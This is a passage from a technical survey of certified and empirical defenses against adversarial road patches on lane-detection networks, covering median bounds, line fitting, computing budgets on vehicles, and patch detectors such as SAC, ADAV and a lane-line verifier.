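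If the image already contains a patch, the interval computed from it must still contain the clean median, because the clean and patched sets differ in at most T values. If an attacker moves the two smallest values above to 5 m, the median becomes 1.85 m and the interval runs from 1.80 to 2.30 m. The interval still includes the clean median of 1.80 m but is seven times as wide as the clean one. With K ≥ 4T + 1, as here, the attacked interval cannot extend beyond the clean views' full range. For column masks, this condition requires nine views and limits patch width to about 0.38 m, as before.

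Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, proved an equivalent result that starts from the tolerance. The number of values an attacker can replace without pushing the median above a limit is the number of values at or below that limit, minus half the total number of values (with the half rounded up). In the example, eight of nine views are below 1.95 m, so an attacker who controls 8 − 5 = 3 views cannot push the median above 1.95 m.

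Hammoudeh and Lowd wrote this lemma for attacks on training data, but it is about sets of numbers, so it also applies to masked views. *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features* (2019) had already suggested using the median for numerical predictions when an attacker corrupts some input features. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) applies the reduction to attacks that change input features.

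For lane detection, the software also has to match lines across views, for example by comparing the nearest line on the car's left in each view. If the detector finds no line in a view, the defense can treat that line as infinitely far away, as in the object detection method. The nine-view interval then stays finite if the detector misses the line in at most two clean views. For polynomial outputs, the defense should evaluate each view's curve at fixed distances and take the median there, because taking the median of each coefficient separately can magnify small errors. An error of 0.00001 in the cubic coefficient moves the line by 1.25 m at a distance of 50 m.

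The same scheme works for detectors that use whole-line anchors. A patch can change which candidate line the detector selects, but this affects the result only in views that contain some of the patch. Certifying the median therefore requires no separate proof about which candidate the detector selects.

### From certified points to a fitted line

A controller rarely uses the raw points. The lane-keeping system in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) uses a network called LaneNet to find the lane pixels and separate them into lines. Software then fits a polynomial to each line, converts it to a bird's-eye view and computes the car's distance from the lane center and its heading relative to the lane. A certificate is useful for steering only if it covers this distance and heading.

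Certificates for individual pixels must first be converted into certificates for lane positions. For example, a row might have certified marking pixels in columns 100, 101 and 102, and one uncertified pixel in column 300. If the patch causes the network to label that pixel as a marking, the average position moves from 101 to about 151, but the median moves only to 101.5. A network that separates lines, as LaneNet does, also needs a certificate that the pixels stay assigned to the same line.

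The next step is the fit. A least-squares line is a weighted sum of the row positions x_i, so its position at distance z is Σ w_i x_i, with

w_i = 1/n + (z − z̄)(z_i − z̄) / Σ(z_j − z̄)²

Here n is the number of rows, z_i is the distance of row i and z̄ is the average distance. If a patch can move row i by at most r_i, it can move the line by at most Σ |w_i| r_i.

In this example, ten rows show the road at 5 m intervals, from 5 to 50 m. On the clean image, the detected points lie on a straight line. Seven rows have a certificate that limits their shift to 5 cm. The other three have none, but the software discards jumps of more than 1 m. The table gives the worst shift of the fitted line at the car for three fitting methods.

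| Rows without a certificate | Least squares, all ten rows | Consensus fit, all ten rows | Least squares, certified rows only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10 and 15 m | 1.04 m | 0.57 m | 0.16 m |
| 20, 25 and 30 m | 0.47 m | 0.57 m | 0.08 m |
| 40, 45 and 50 m | 0.47 m | 0.37 m | 0.09 m |

The consensus fit picks the line that passes within 5 cm of the most points, which is the idea behind RANSAC. The clean line passes that close to all seven certified points, so the chosen line must also fit at least seven points. At most three of those are uncertified, so at least four are certified, and at those four rows the chosen line is within 10 cm of the clean line. If the four rows are the farthest ones, a small tilt between 35 and 50 m can put the chosen line 0.57 m away from the clean line at the car.

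A consensus fit is therefore not always better than least squares, but its bound does not depend on the 1 m cutoff. If the software accepted jumps of 3 m, the least-squares shifts would be 3.04, 1.27 and 1.27 m, while the consensus figures would stay the same. Some other robust methods, such as Theil–Sen, offer no protection here. Theil–Sen takes the median slope over all pairs of points, and 24 of the 45 pairs include at least one of the three uncertified rows.

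Dropping the uncertified rows works best, but the car has to identify them while a patch may be in view. It can use the median intervals to do this, because a patch can widen a row's interval but cannot make a narrow interval exclude the clean position.

The figures also depend heavily on the type of curve. If only the rows from 20 to 50 m are certified, the worst shift at the car is 0.16 m for a straight line, 0.58 m for a quadratic curve and 2.55 m for a cubic one. OpenPilot 0.7.0 fitted cubic curves. A patch that removes the nearest rows would leave such a curve almost unconstrained at the car's position, even if every distant row had a good certificate. A simpler curve would give a tighter bound but fit real bends less well.

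### Certified keypoint detectors

*Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) also certifies position outputs, by analyzing the network itself. The networks it studies find 23 points on a parked airplane, and software computes the airplane's position and orientation from them. A network produces one heatmap per point, and the highest value marks the point's location. To prove robustness, the researchers divided each heatmap into blocks and checked that the block around the correct point always keeps the highest average. This turns a position into a class, much as row anchors do. The allowed error in the airplane's pose determines the size of the blocks.

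The proof covers every blend of a clean image with a few altered versions of it. The alterations were 3 × 3 pixel squares of random content, pasted-in people and vehicles, brightness changes of up to 2 levels out of 255, and contrast changes of up to 1%.

The smaller network had about 657,000 parameters and took 64 × 64 pixel images as input. With two altered versions per image and a pose tolerance of 15° and 6 m (30 m along the third axis), the method verified 88.5% of images when the pasted objects lay beside the airplane. When the objects overlapped the airplane, it verified 74.1%, or 50.4% with four altered versions per image. For a ResNet-18 with 12 million parameters, it verified about 94% of images with the random squares, but the average proof took 5 minutes, or 26 minutes when the squares lay on the airplane.

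The guarantee for the final pose is not a complete proof, because it assumes that the heatmaps are symmetric around their peak and uses a linear approximation to convert pose errors into point errors. In tests with the largest allowed point errors, the pose stayed within tolerance in at least 98.8% of cases.

The 2024 method also gives each point its own error limit, which makes it stricter than necessary. In *From Decoupled to Coupled*, Luo and Liu (2026) replace these separate limits with a joint one. They compute a set that contains every heatmap the network could produce for the allowed inputs. A solver then searches this set for a heatmap whose peaks violate the joint limit. If there is none, the image is certified. If the solver finds one, the result is inconclusive, because the set also contains heatmaps the network would never produce.

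The next table compares the two methods on the smaller network, with pasted objects. The tolerance along the third axis is again five times the stated distance.

| Pose tolerance | Separate limits, one object beside the airplane | Joint limit, one object beside the airplane | Joint limit, four versions with objects on the airplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° and 4 m | 47.5% | 99.5% | 51.6% |
| 5° and 2 m | 0% | 99.0% | 46.8% |
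| 2° and 0.8 m | 0% | 71.6% | 20.9% |
| 1° and 0.4 m | 0% | 10.3% | 1.9% |

At the strictest tolerance, random tests found no violation in 88.7% of the images with one object beside the airplane, so the 10.3% figure is low mostly because of the limits of the proof. Average computing times ranged from 9 seconds to about 4 minutes per image.

A joint limit would suit lanes well. In the ten-row example, suppose the fitted line may move by at most 0.2 m at the car. Equal separate limits then allow each row to shift by only 0.11 m. If all rows shift together by 0.15 m, the line also moves by 0.15 m, which is acceptable, but every separate check fails. A joint limit, which can be set on the weighted sum, allows this shift.

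Extending the proof from image blends to patches is harder. A blend of five images has only four free quantities, whereas a patch has one for every pixel and color channel. A 1 m square at the bottom of OpenPilot's input has about 17,000, and the proof would have to hold at every position on the road. Interval bounds already became loose for 5 × 5 patches on tiny photos. The proof would also have to cover lines that disappear and points that switch to another line, neither of which can happen with 23 fixed points on an airplane. Masked views avoid the problem of patch content because they treat the network as a black box.

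### Networks with memory

All these bounds assume that a patch affects only some of the views. If the views share a memory of earlier frames, a patch in one frame affects every view of the next frame, so T equals K and the median gives no bound.

Giving each view its own memory helps only if the same views stay free of the patch. If the masks are fixed in the image, a patch moves down the frame as the car approaches and can pass through the visible rows of every view. The masks could instead stay fixed to the road. Each of five views might show every fifth 2 m strip of road and hide the rest, and the software would use wheel speed readings to move the strips between frames. A patch up to 2 m long would then touch at most two views for the whole approach. The guarantee would cover one patch at a time, because a second patch farther along could alter the memories of other views. The software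 would have to clear the memories regularly or rebuild them from a fixed number of recent frames to recover.

A developer could also remove the memory from the network and smooth its output afterward with a simple filter, whose response to an error is easy to calculate. If each new estimate is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the latest measurement, a 1 m error in one frame moves the estimate by 20 cm, and about 7 cm remain five frames later. The same error lasting 18 frames, the average duration of a successful attack in the Dirty Road Patch study, moves the estimate by 98 cm. A median over recent frames would need to cover at least 37 frames, or almost two seconds of driving, to exclude those 18, and a median that long would respond too slowly to real curves.

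## Computing time on a vehicle

OpenPilot 0.7.0 processes 20 camera images a second, so a defense that checks every image has at most 50 ms for each. The lane network and the controller need part of that time. Several processors could work on different images in turn, but the steering would then respond to an older view of the road. An alert can arrive somewhat later than a lane estimate, because the Dirty Road Patch took 0.9 s on average to push a car out of its lane.

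Networks built for speed leave some of this time free, at least on desktop hardware. According to its developers' 2020 report, BiSeNetV2, one of the segmentation networks in the study by Shekhar and colleagues, processed 156 images a second on a desktop graphics card, or one every 6.4 ms. At that speed, seven passes through the network fit into 50 ms. The light version of UltraFast, the row-anchor detector, exceeded 300 images a second, which allows about fifteen passes in the same time.

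Processors in cars vary widely. Devices from comma.ai use a smartphone processor. NVIDIA rates its Orin chip for cars at 254 trillion operations a second and the newer Thor at about 1,000 trillion, but these are peak rates for low-precision arithmetic, and other driving tasks share the chip. Speed tests of defenses rarely use such hardware, except for empirical defenses like *PatchBlock*. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports speeds from a workstation GPU, a setup it describes as better suited to the cloud.

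### Counting passes

The cost of a masking defense is roughly the number of masked images times the cost of one pass. Along one direction of the image, the number of masks is

K = ⌈(n − m)/s⌉ + 1, with m = p + s − 1

Here n is the length of the image (its width for column masks and its height for row masks), p is the length of the patch, m is the length of each mask, and s is the stride, the distance between the starts of neighboring masks. For block masks, the number of masks is the count along the width times the count along the height. Certified detection takes K passes plus one for the unmasked image.

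The table gives the formula's results for a patch of up to 171 × 33 pixels, the size at which a 1 m square appears at the bottom of OpenPilot's 512 × 256 input.

| Stride | Column masks | Row masks | Block masks | Block masks below the horizon only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 342 | 224 | 76,608 | 60,192 |
| 16 pixels | 22 | 14 | 308 | 242 |
| 32 pixels | 11 | 7 | 77 | 66 |
| 64 pixels | 6 | 4 | 24 | 18 |

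A wider stride saves a great deal of time but requires larger masks. A block mask hides 7% of the input at a stride of 16 pixels and 17% at 64 pixels. Larger masks make certificates rarer and false alarms more common.

PatchCleanser's second round makes its running time depend on the image. With the 36 masks that Saxena and colleagues used, an image takes 36 passes if all labels agree, 71 if one mask disagrees, and at most 666. An attacker can slow the defense down by causing disagreement, so a vehicle has to reserve time for the worst case or treat an unfinished check as an alert. Against two patches, the first round alone needs all 666 mask combinations.

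CertMask's single round does not necessarily take less computing time, because six masks have to cover each patch position. For patches covering 2% of an ImageNet image, the formula of Lyu and colleagues gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks.

### The running time of Demasked Smoothing

Yatsura and colleagues ran Demasked Smoothing on the 2,000 validation images of ADE20K with five V100 GPUs. Certified detection took about 2 hours, or 18 GPU-seconds per image, which is 360 times the 50 ms budget. Certified recovery took about 1.2 hours, or 10.8 GPU-seconds per image, which is 216 times the budget.

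These totals probably include a lot of work besides running the networks. The paper's column-mask example for detection uses twenty masks, whereas recovery uses five to nine. If time were proportional to the number of masks, detection would take at least twice as long as recovery, but it took only 1.7 times as long. With twenty and five masks, a fixed time of 8.4 s per image plus about 0.5 s per mask would fit both figures. Loading images and scoring the results might explain the fixed part, and a vehicle could avoid much of it. Even then, a single mask would take ten times the time budget for the whole image.

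Yatsura and colleagues did not time inpainting separately. They estimate that masking and inpainting together take about as long as segmentation, so inpainting probably accounts for close to half of the time per mask.

Smaller networks would reduce the computing time. If segmentation and inpainting each took 6.4 ms, the five recovery masks would need 64 ms. The ten road strips proposed earlier for detection would need 134 ms, including the unmasked pass. Training the lane network on masked images might make inpainting unnecessary, which would cut these times to 32 ms for recovery and 70 ms for detection. Recovery would then fit the budget on a desktop card, with 18 ms left for everything else.

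### PatchCURE's trade between accuracy and speed

According to Xiang and colleagues, many strong certified defenses need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model. PatchCURE reduces this computation by splitting the network in two. The first part runs once on the whole image and, like PatchGuard's network, has small receptive fields. PatchCURE then masks the resulting features and repeats only the second part for each combination of masks.

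If the first part contains a share a of the network's computation and the defense makes N masked runs, the total cost in full passes is about

C = a + (1 − a)N

For a network with 12 layers split after the ninth, a is 0.75. With eight masked runs, C is 2.75 instead of 8. The paper's operation count for this version is 2.8 times that of the undefended network, close to the formula's 2.75.

The next table shows results for ImageNet with patches covering 2% of the image, on one RTX A4000 GPU. The PatchCURE versions use ViT-B, a vision transformer that divides the image into a 14 × 14 grid of squares. In the first part of the model, each feature can depend on only one or two columns of squares.

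| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second | Time for one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 0% | 192 | 7.5 ms |
| PatchCURE, one column, split after layer 12 | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182 | 9.8 ms |
| PatchCURE, two columns, split after layer 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 190 | 10.3 ms |
| PatchCURE, two columns, split after layer 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58 | 21.1 ms |
| PatchCURE, two columns, split after layer 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34 | 32.4 ms |
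| PatchCURE, two columns, split after layer 3 | 82.1% | 47.8% | 24 | 44.1 ms |
| PatchCleanser, fast version | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 | 82.7 ms |
| PatchCleanser, most robust version | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 | 460.6 ms |

No version with a listed time below 50 ms certifies more than 47.8% of images, so meeting the deadline lowers certified accuracy by at least 13 percentage points. On a processor five times slower than the A4000, only the versions at about 10 ms would come close to the deadline. A car at 65 mph would travel 13 m before PatchCleanser's most robust version produced a result. The listed times are for clean images, and an attack that makes the labels disagree would trigger PatchCleanser's second round and slow it further.

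For detection, the fastest PatchCURE version certified 64.7% of images at 197 images a second. Minority Reports with the same kind of network certified 74.3% at 2.5 images a second. In these figures, a false alarm on a clean image counts as an error.

PatchCURE also makes defending against two patches computationally practical. One version certified 34.9% of images against two 32 × 32 patches at 165 images a second. Patch size is still a concern on the road, because the fastest two-column version lost certified accuracy most quickly as the patch grew.

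### Masking features in a lane network

PatchGuard++, an earlier detector, also masks features instead of pixels. It extracts the features once with a convolutional network, then slides a mask over them and repeats only the final classification step. Xiang and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, Minority Reports, which reruns the whole network for every mask, requires 100 times as much computation as PatchGuard++.

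Its alert rule ignores masked predictions whose confidence is below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but leaves fewer images certified. On ImageNet with 2% patches, a threshold of 0.5 gave 60.9% clean and 39.0% certified accuracy, while 0.8 gave 62.9% and 28.0%.

A lane network could use the method of PatchGuard++, which computes each feature from a region of 33 × 33 pixels and masks features that a patch may have corrupted. A small region is often enough to recognize paint, and later layers could join the pieces into lines. However, a patch corrupts every feature whose region overlaps it. In OpenPilot's input, a patch that covers 1 m of road beginning 15 m ahead is only about 5 pixels high, but with 33 × 33 regions it would corrupt features centered on the road from about 12 to 21 m ahead. The mask would have to hide all of them. Smaller regions would reduce this loss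 but make it harder to distinguish a lane marking from a crack or a shadow.

### Road-only masks and batching

A defense against road-surface patches does not need masks over the sky. OpenPilot's crop already cuts out most of the sky, so limiting block masks to the area below the horizon removes only about a fifth of them in most rows of the table above. The reduction would be larger on the full camera frame, where about half the pixel rows lie above the horizon. With this limit, the guarantee does not cover patches on other vehicles or roadside signs.

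Strips measured in meters use the road area more efficiently. Five strips of 11 m could replace the ten 6 m strips proposed earlier, but each would hide almost twice as much of the lane.

Batching, or sending several images through the network together, increases speed only until the processor is fully occupied. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, the undefended network processed 113 images a second with a batch size of one, 191 with four, and 200 with 32. PatchCleanser's speed rose only from 2.0 to 2.1 images a second. A vehicle can batch the masked copies of a single frame without delay, but to batch four camera frames it would have to wait 150 ms for the last one.

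More processors can reduce the delay further. Yatsura and colleagues point out that the masked images share no data, so separate processors can handle all of them at once. The delay then falls to about one round of masking, inpainting and segmentation, but the total computation stays the same.

### Spreading masks over successive frames

A vehicle could also run one mask per frame. Lyu and colleagues briefly suggest repeating masks over several frames, but leave defenses for video to future work. With ten strip masks, a detector without inpainting would need two passes per frame, one masked and one unmasked, instead of eleven. Cycling through all ten masks would take half a second, during which a car at 65 mph covers 14.5 m.

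The simplest version compares the masked and unmasked outputs of the same frame. Its guarantee covers only frames in which the current mask hides the patch, typically one in ten. In the others, a patch could bend the detected lane lines without triggering an alert. If the masks stay fixed in the image, the patch can also move from a strip that has not yet been masked in the current cycle into one that already has.

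Storing the masked outputs gives a stronger guarantee. The detector compares the current unmasked lane position with the last ten masked ones and raises an alert if any of them differs from it by more than a tolerance τ. At least one stored position is unaffected by the patch, because it comes from a frame in which a mask hid the patch or the patch was not yet in view. The 2τ bound for masks applied to a single frame therefore still holds.

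The argument requires masks that stay fixed to the road, so that every patch gets covered in turn, and a network without memory. The software must also convert old lane positions to the car's current position, using wheel speeds and a gyroscope instead of camera images, which the patch can alter. The guarantee compares the patched images with clean ones from the same camera positions, not with the path the car would have taken without the attack.

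Errors in this conversion increase the disagreement between frames. A heading error of 0.2° shifts a lane line by 10 cm at a distance of 30 m, and braking can tilt the camera enough to cause much larger distance errors. Raising the tolerance to allow for these errors loosens the bound, but leaving it unchanged leads to more false alarms. The 2τ guarantee no longer applies where the detector raises an alarm on the clean road.

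Comparing pixel labels across frames is harder still. At 65 mph, a point on the road 15 m ahead moves down by about 8 pixel rows between two frames of OpenPilot's input. Software can shift the old labels to match, but a distant marking is only a few pixels wide, so a small alignment error can cause all its labels to mismatch. Comparing lane positions in meters is less sensitive to such errors.

Certified recovery can use stored positions in the same way. If five views show different strips of road and a patch can affect at most two of them, the median bound still holds when each view comes from a different frame. The oldest view is 200 ms old, and the car has moved 5.8 m since the camera recorded it. But with only five views, one poor conversion can widen the guaranteed interval.

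## Detectors that look for signs of a patch

Most empirical detectors run the main network once or twice and add a smaller check, whereas masking defenses need dozens of passes. The check measures something that patches tend to change, such as the network's internal values, the certainty of its output, the texture of the image or the agreement between successive frames. A normal measurement does not prove that there is no patch.

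Researchers have tested most of these detectors on classifiers and object detectors, not on lane networks. The broadest comparison is *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which covers eleven defenses and eleven object detectors. Its main test uses patches placed on people to hide them from the object detectors.

### Strong activations inside the network

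A small patch often changes the output by producing very large values inside the network, as the PatchGuard researchers found for ResNet-50. Z-Mask, a defense that Rossolini and colleagues published in 2023, uses this effect. It measures how unusual an internal value a is by its z-score,

z = (a − μ)/σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of such values on ordinary images. The defense masks regions with unusually high scores, and the network then processes the masked image.

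In tests by Zheng and colleagues, Z-Mask raised average precision for detecting people from 30.7% to 56.7% under attack. The benefit varied widely, and average precision was 6.4% in the worst case.

### Uncertainty in the output

A segmentation network outputs a probability for every class at every pixel. Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, compute three measures of uncertainty from these probabilities. If p₁ is the highest probability at a pixel and p₂ the second highest, the measures are

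- entropy, E = −Σ p log p, summed over all classes
- variation ratio, V = 1 − p₁
- probability margin, M = 1 − p₁ + p₂

For a pixel with probabilities of 0.5 for marking, 0.4 for road and 0.1 for sidewalk, E is 0.94, V is 0.5 and M is 0.9. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the values fall to 0.11, 0.02 and 0.03.

The detector averages each measure and the probability of each class over the image. A small classifier uses these averages to label the whole image as clean or attacked. The researchers train the classifier on clean images and one kind of attack, and test it on other kinds. The method needs no extra pass through the segmentation network.

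On Cityscapes, the detector's accuracy reached nearly 100% for some attacks that used faint noise. A patch attack was harder to detect on the network that it disturbed less. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024) reports an average accuracy of 89.4% over many attacks on five networks, but none of those attacks used a patch. Both studies give the accuracy at whichever threshold worked best on the test images, so a detector in a car, with a fixed threshold, would probably be less accurate.

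Averaging V over the whole image works poorly for lanes because lane markings fill less than 2% of OpenPilot's input. Even if V rose by 0.5 on every marking pixel, the average would rise by less than 0.01. A lane detector could average only the pixels near the predicted lines, but it would still miss a patch that makes the network confident about a wrong line. Maag and Fischer found attacks that lowered uncertainty below its normal level.

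### Texture and learned appearance

Jedi, a defense from 2023, searches for image regions with high entropy and removes them. This entropy describes the variety of pixel values in a small window, not the uncertainty of the output. If q_k is the share of pixels with brightness k, the entropy is

H = −Σ q_k log₂ q_k

The entropy of a window ranges from 0 bits, when it is uniform gray, to 8 bits, when all 256 brightness levels are equally common. PAD, from 2024, uses a large general-purpose segmentation network to find regions whose content does not fit their surroundings. It takes about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for use in a car.

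Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, train a network to recognize patches instead of choosing a signal by hand. In their defense, SAC, a small segmentation network first labels each pixel as patch or background. A shape completion step then assumes that the patch is a square of one of several sizes, and masks every square that nearly matches the predicted region. A square with sides of s pixels is a near match if

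d/s² ≤ γ

Here d is the number of pixels at which the square and the predicted region differ. If the prediction is at least this accurate for the true patch, the final mask always covers the whole patch. For a square 100 pixels on each side and γ = 0.1, the prediction may be wrong at up to 1,000 pixels. The guarantee is conditional because an attacker may be able to cause more errors than that.

On the COCO photo collection, SAC raised average precision under attack with 100 × 100 pixel patches by 30.6 points, to 45.0%, and left the 49.0% score on clean images unchanged. On photos of printed patches, SAC cut the attack success rate from 8.0% to 2.2%. *PatchZero* (2022) also uses a learned detector to label patch pixels. It enlarges the mask by a few pixels to catch missed edges, then fills the masked area with average pixel values.

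The table, from the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, shows how six of the defenses performed against patches that were not designed to evade them. Without a defense, average precision was 30.7%.

| Defense | Signal | Average precision | Lowest value in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Mask | Strong internal activations | 56.7% | 6.4% |
| Jedi | High local entropy | 58.9% | 19.0% |
| SAC | Learned patch appearance | 60.9% | 20.6% |
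| Local gradient smoothing | Sharp changes in brightness | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| PAD | Regions that do not fit their surroundings | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NutNet | Difference from clean images, using a generative model | 76.5% | 55.8% |

SAC was the fastest of the nine empirical defenses in the comparison, and NutNet was also among the faster ones.

These scores measure how well the object detector works after the defense has masked or smoothed part of the image, not how accurately the defense finds the patch. A defense called NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet prevented more attacks. PAD found the patches in photos of real scenes but also tended to mistake people for patches and remove them. A similar mistake on a road could erase a lane marking from the image even when there is no attack.

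### Changes between frames

*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) presents ADAV, a patch detector that computes the mean squared difference between an object detector's current output and its output half a second earlier. This difference averaged 25.5 between clean frames and 46.9 when a patch had appeared during that half second.

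If the difference exceeds a threshold, ADAV calculates which pixels contributed most to it. It adds up these contributions in windows of 20 × 20 pixels, masks the windows with unusually high totals and runs the object detector again.

Mu tested ADAV on 100 dashcam videos from the BDD100K collection, each with and without a synthetic moving patch. When the patch was close to full size or larger, it triggered an alarm in 95% of the frames that contained it, and 83% of alarms were correct. For smaller patches, these figures were 52% and 71%. Combined with the reported accuracy, each pair of figures implies a false alarm on about 19% of frames without a patch.

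Mu considers false alarms less important than missed patches, because the masking step may leave a clean image unchanged. This reasoning would not apply to a lane system that asks the driver to take over after each alarm. ADAV is fast enough for a car's frame rate, at least on a T4 data-center GPU. It processed 56 frames a second on clean images and 20 on attacked ones, compared with 63 without the defense.

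ADAV assumes that the first half second of video is clean. It then uses its own later outputs as references, which could let a slow drift go undetected. A lane version might raise an alarm when a line moves more than 0.2 m in half a second, after correcting for the car's own motion. A patch could then shift the line by 0.4 m, more than the 0.285 m needed to leave a narrow local lane, within a second and without triggering the alarm. The test patches appeared suddenly, but a patch on the road comes into view gradually, which gives it more opportunity to cause this drift.

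### A network that verifies lane lines

*Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Ju and Wagner, 2021) presents an attack detector specifically for lane perception. The detector leaves the lane network unchanged and checks whether the road under each predicted line looks like a lane line.

The software fits a cubic curve to the predicted points. At each pixel along the curve, it extracts a short row of pixels across the curve, then stacks these rows into a straightened image of 128 × 40 pixels. A real marking should run straight down the middle of this image, whatever the curvature of the road. A small network with two convolutional layers and one linear layer classifies the image as real or fake.

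For training, the researchers took real lines from TuSimple, a collection of highway images with lane labels. They made fake lines by drawing curves that start on a real line and leave it farther ahead. They also trained the network on attacked examples, with a higher penalty for accepting a fake line than for rejecting a real one. A purely linear classifier missed about 88 to 97% of the fakes.

The researchers tested the verifier with LaneNet on 512 × 288 pixel images. One attack changed every pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. The other attacks used a 100 × 100 pixel patch, either kept at that size or scaled down with distance to look like a patch about 0.9 m square on the road. The adaptive versions attacked LaneNet first and then the verifier. The last column shows the adaptive results at a stricter setting, with the threshold set to flag only 1% of real lines.

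| Attack | Fakes missed, verifier ignored | Fakes missed, adaptive | Real lines flagged | Fakes missed, adaptive, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to every pixel | 3.9% | 9.8% | 4.0–4.3% | 49.6% |
| Fixed-size patch | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3.9–4.2% | 7.1% |
| Patch scaled with distance | 1.7% | 2.3% | 4.5–5.3% | 9.9% |

The verifier took about 3 ms on a desktop graphics card, a small part of a 50 ms time budget, and slowed the whole system from 29.8 to 27 frames a second. The false alarms are a bigger problem, since flagging one real line in 20 or 25 would produce frequent warnings in continuous driving.

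The patch results probably overstate the protection. The patches changed LaneNet's output only near them and seldom produced the whole line the attack aimed for. The average overlap with the intended result was 0.21 for fixed-size patches and 0.08 for scaled ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Xu and colleagues used the intended curve, not the line LaneNet detected, to extract the image for the verifier. Much of that curve could cross ordinary road beyond the patch, where no marking made it look real.

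A patch as wide as the lane would control nearly all the pixels the verifier examines. In this respect, the attack on every pixel is the closer comparison, although its changes were much fainter than a printed patch's. Its adaptive version escaped detection in 9.8% of cases, or almost half at the stricter setting. These rates may understate the risk, because the attack's two stages were separate and could undo each other's effects. Xu and colleagues list an attack on both networks together as future work.

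### Real markings and imitations

The Dirty Road Patch bends the predicted lines away from the real markings, so they resemble the fake lines in the verifier's training data. An image strip extracted along such a line would show the real marking near the car, but farther ahead the marking would leave the strip at an angle. The verifier would probably reject the line if the attacker had not prepared for this check.

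Smaller errors are harder to catch. If the strip were 40 pixels wide in OpenPilot's input, the strip for a line 0.285 m off would still contain the real marking at distances beyond about 13 m. The verifier could reject the line for being off-center, but the fake lines it was trained on bent away from the marking instead of running beside it.

The verifier would probably accept a well-painted fake line as real, and painted lines often misled the networks that Sato and Chen tested. It could also accept old markings that a road crew has not fully removed. The verifier might still reduce the threat by forcing attackers to use more conspicuous patterns, since short white lines rarely succeeded against OpenPilot.

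The verifier also checks only the lines that the lane network reports, so it cannot detect a missing line. Nor can it check the predicted driving path that OpenPilot 0.7.0 combined with the lane lines, because that path follows no marking. A second check could search for bright markings that no predicted line follows. This would help against attacks that leave the real markings visible, but it would need exceptions for arrows, crosswalks and merging lanes.

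### Attacks that account for the detector

Chiang and colleagues broke both local gradient smoothing and digital watermarking, which masks regions where small pixel changes have an unusually large effect on the classifier's error. Against 60 × 60 pixel patches, accuracy with digital watermarking was 45% under an ordinary attack and 5% under an adaptive one, and accuracy with local gradient smoothing was 3% under an adaptive attack. The attacker could place patches only in the corners of the image, so an attacker free to place them anywhere might have lowered accuracy further.

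Adaptive attacks easily bypassed SAC in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, although Liu and colleagues had reported that it withstood strong ones. The independent test deserves more weight because developers may not find the best attack on their own method.

PAD remained fairly robust. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to its complex segmentation network, which makes adaptive patches hard to compute. This kind of protection may be temporary, because digital watermarking also contained a step that obstructed the usual computation, and Chiang and colleagues overcame it with a simple approximation.

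Z-Mask and Jedi appear to have a sounder basis. According to Zheng and colleagues, a patch that evades them by avoiding strong activations or high entropy also loses some of its effect. The Dirty Road Patch may be an exception, at least for entropy, because it succeeded in nearly every scenario even though its narrow range of grays limits its entropy.

The other detectors have had weaker tests or none. Maag and Fischer assume that the attacker does not know their classifier or does not attack it. Mu argues that even patches that change would have to pass the comparison between frames, but does not test patches designed to pass it.

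### Unfamiliar patches and natural noise

A detector can also fail when the attacker knows nothing about it, because the patch looks different from those in its training data. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, measured this with ten patch designs on ImageNet and COCO photos. Their detectors pass features from an image network to a simple classifier, which decides whether a patch is present.

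The best detector was about 99% accurate when tested on the same patch design it was trained on. When detectors were trained on one design and tested on the other nine, the best combination averaged 79.9% accuracy on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. Natural kinds of image noise lowered accuracy by another 5 to 6 percentage points. For the same type of detector, average accuracy ranged from 73% to 86% depending on the training patch.

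Adding Gaussian noise to the patched images made the patches more effective against classifiers, raising the attack success rate on a ResNet-18 from 46% to 78%. This is another reason for caution about noise as a defense for lane networks, where the two earlier studies disagreed.

Zheng and colleagues found a similar weakness with patches that look like natural pictures. Against one such design, SAC lowered average precision by 0.01 points, and PAD raised it by only 9.7 points. These patches were weak attacks, so there was less damage to repair. The researchers attribute the poor results to how far the patches' overall appearance was from the examples the defenses had learned. They found that sharp detail did not explain the results, because natural-looking and ordinary patches contained similar amounts of it.

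Retraining SAC on the new, more varied collection raised its average precision from 4.2% to 71.3% against a patch design that was not in the training set. Road patches might also become easier to detect if the training data included them.

### A gray patch across the lane

The Dirty Road Patch has no color, little contrast and a much larger area than the patches used to obtain most of these results. Its limited range of grays makes texture a weaker signal. If a patch uses 32 of the 256 brightness levels, its entropy cannot exceed 5 bits, and ordinary asphalt with the same range could reach the same value.

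A large patch may also mislead the lane model without pushing any activation far from its normal range. A small patch has to outweigh the evidence from the rest of the image, but a patch that covers most of the visible lane can change much of that evidence directly.

Methods that compare one region with the rest of the image can fail outright. ADAV masks a window if its score exceeds the median by more than λ times the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the scores. Suppose windows on clean road score 1 and windows on the patch score 10. If the patch fills a tenth of the image, the median is 1 and the interquartile range is 0, so ADAV masks the patch.

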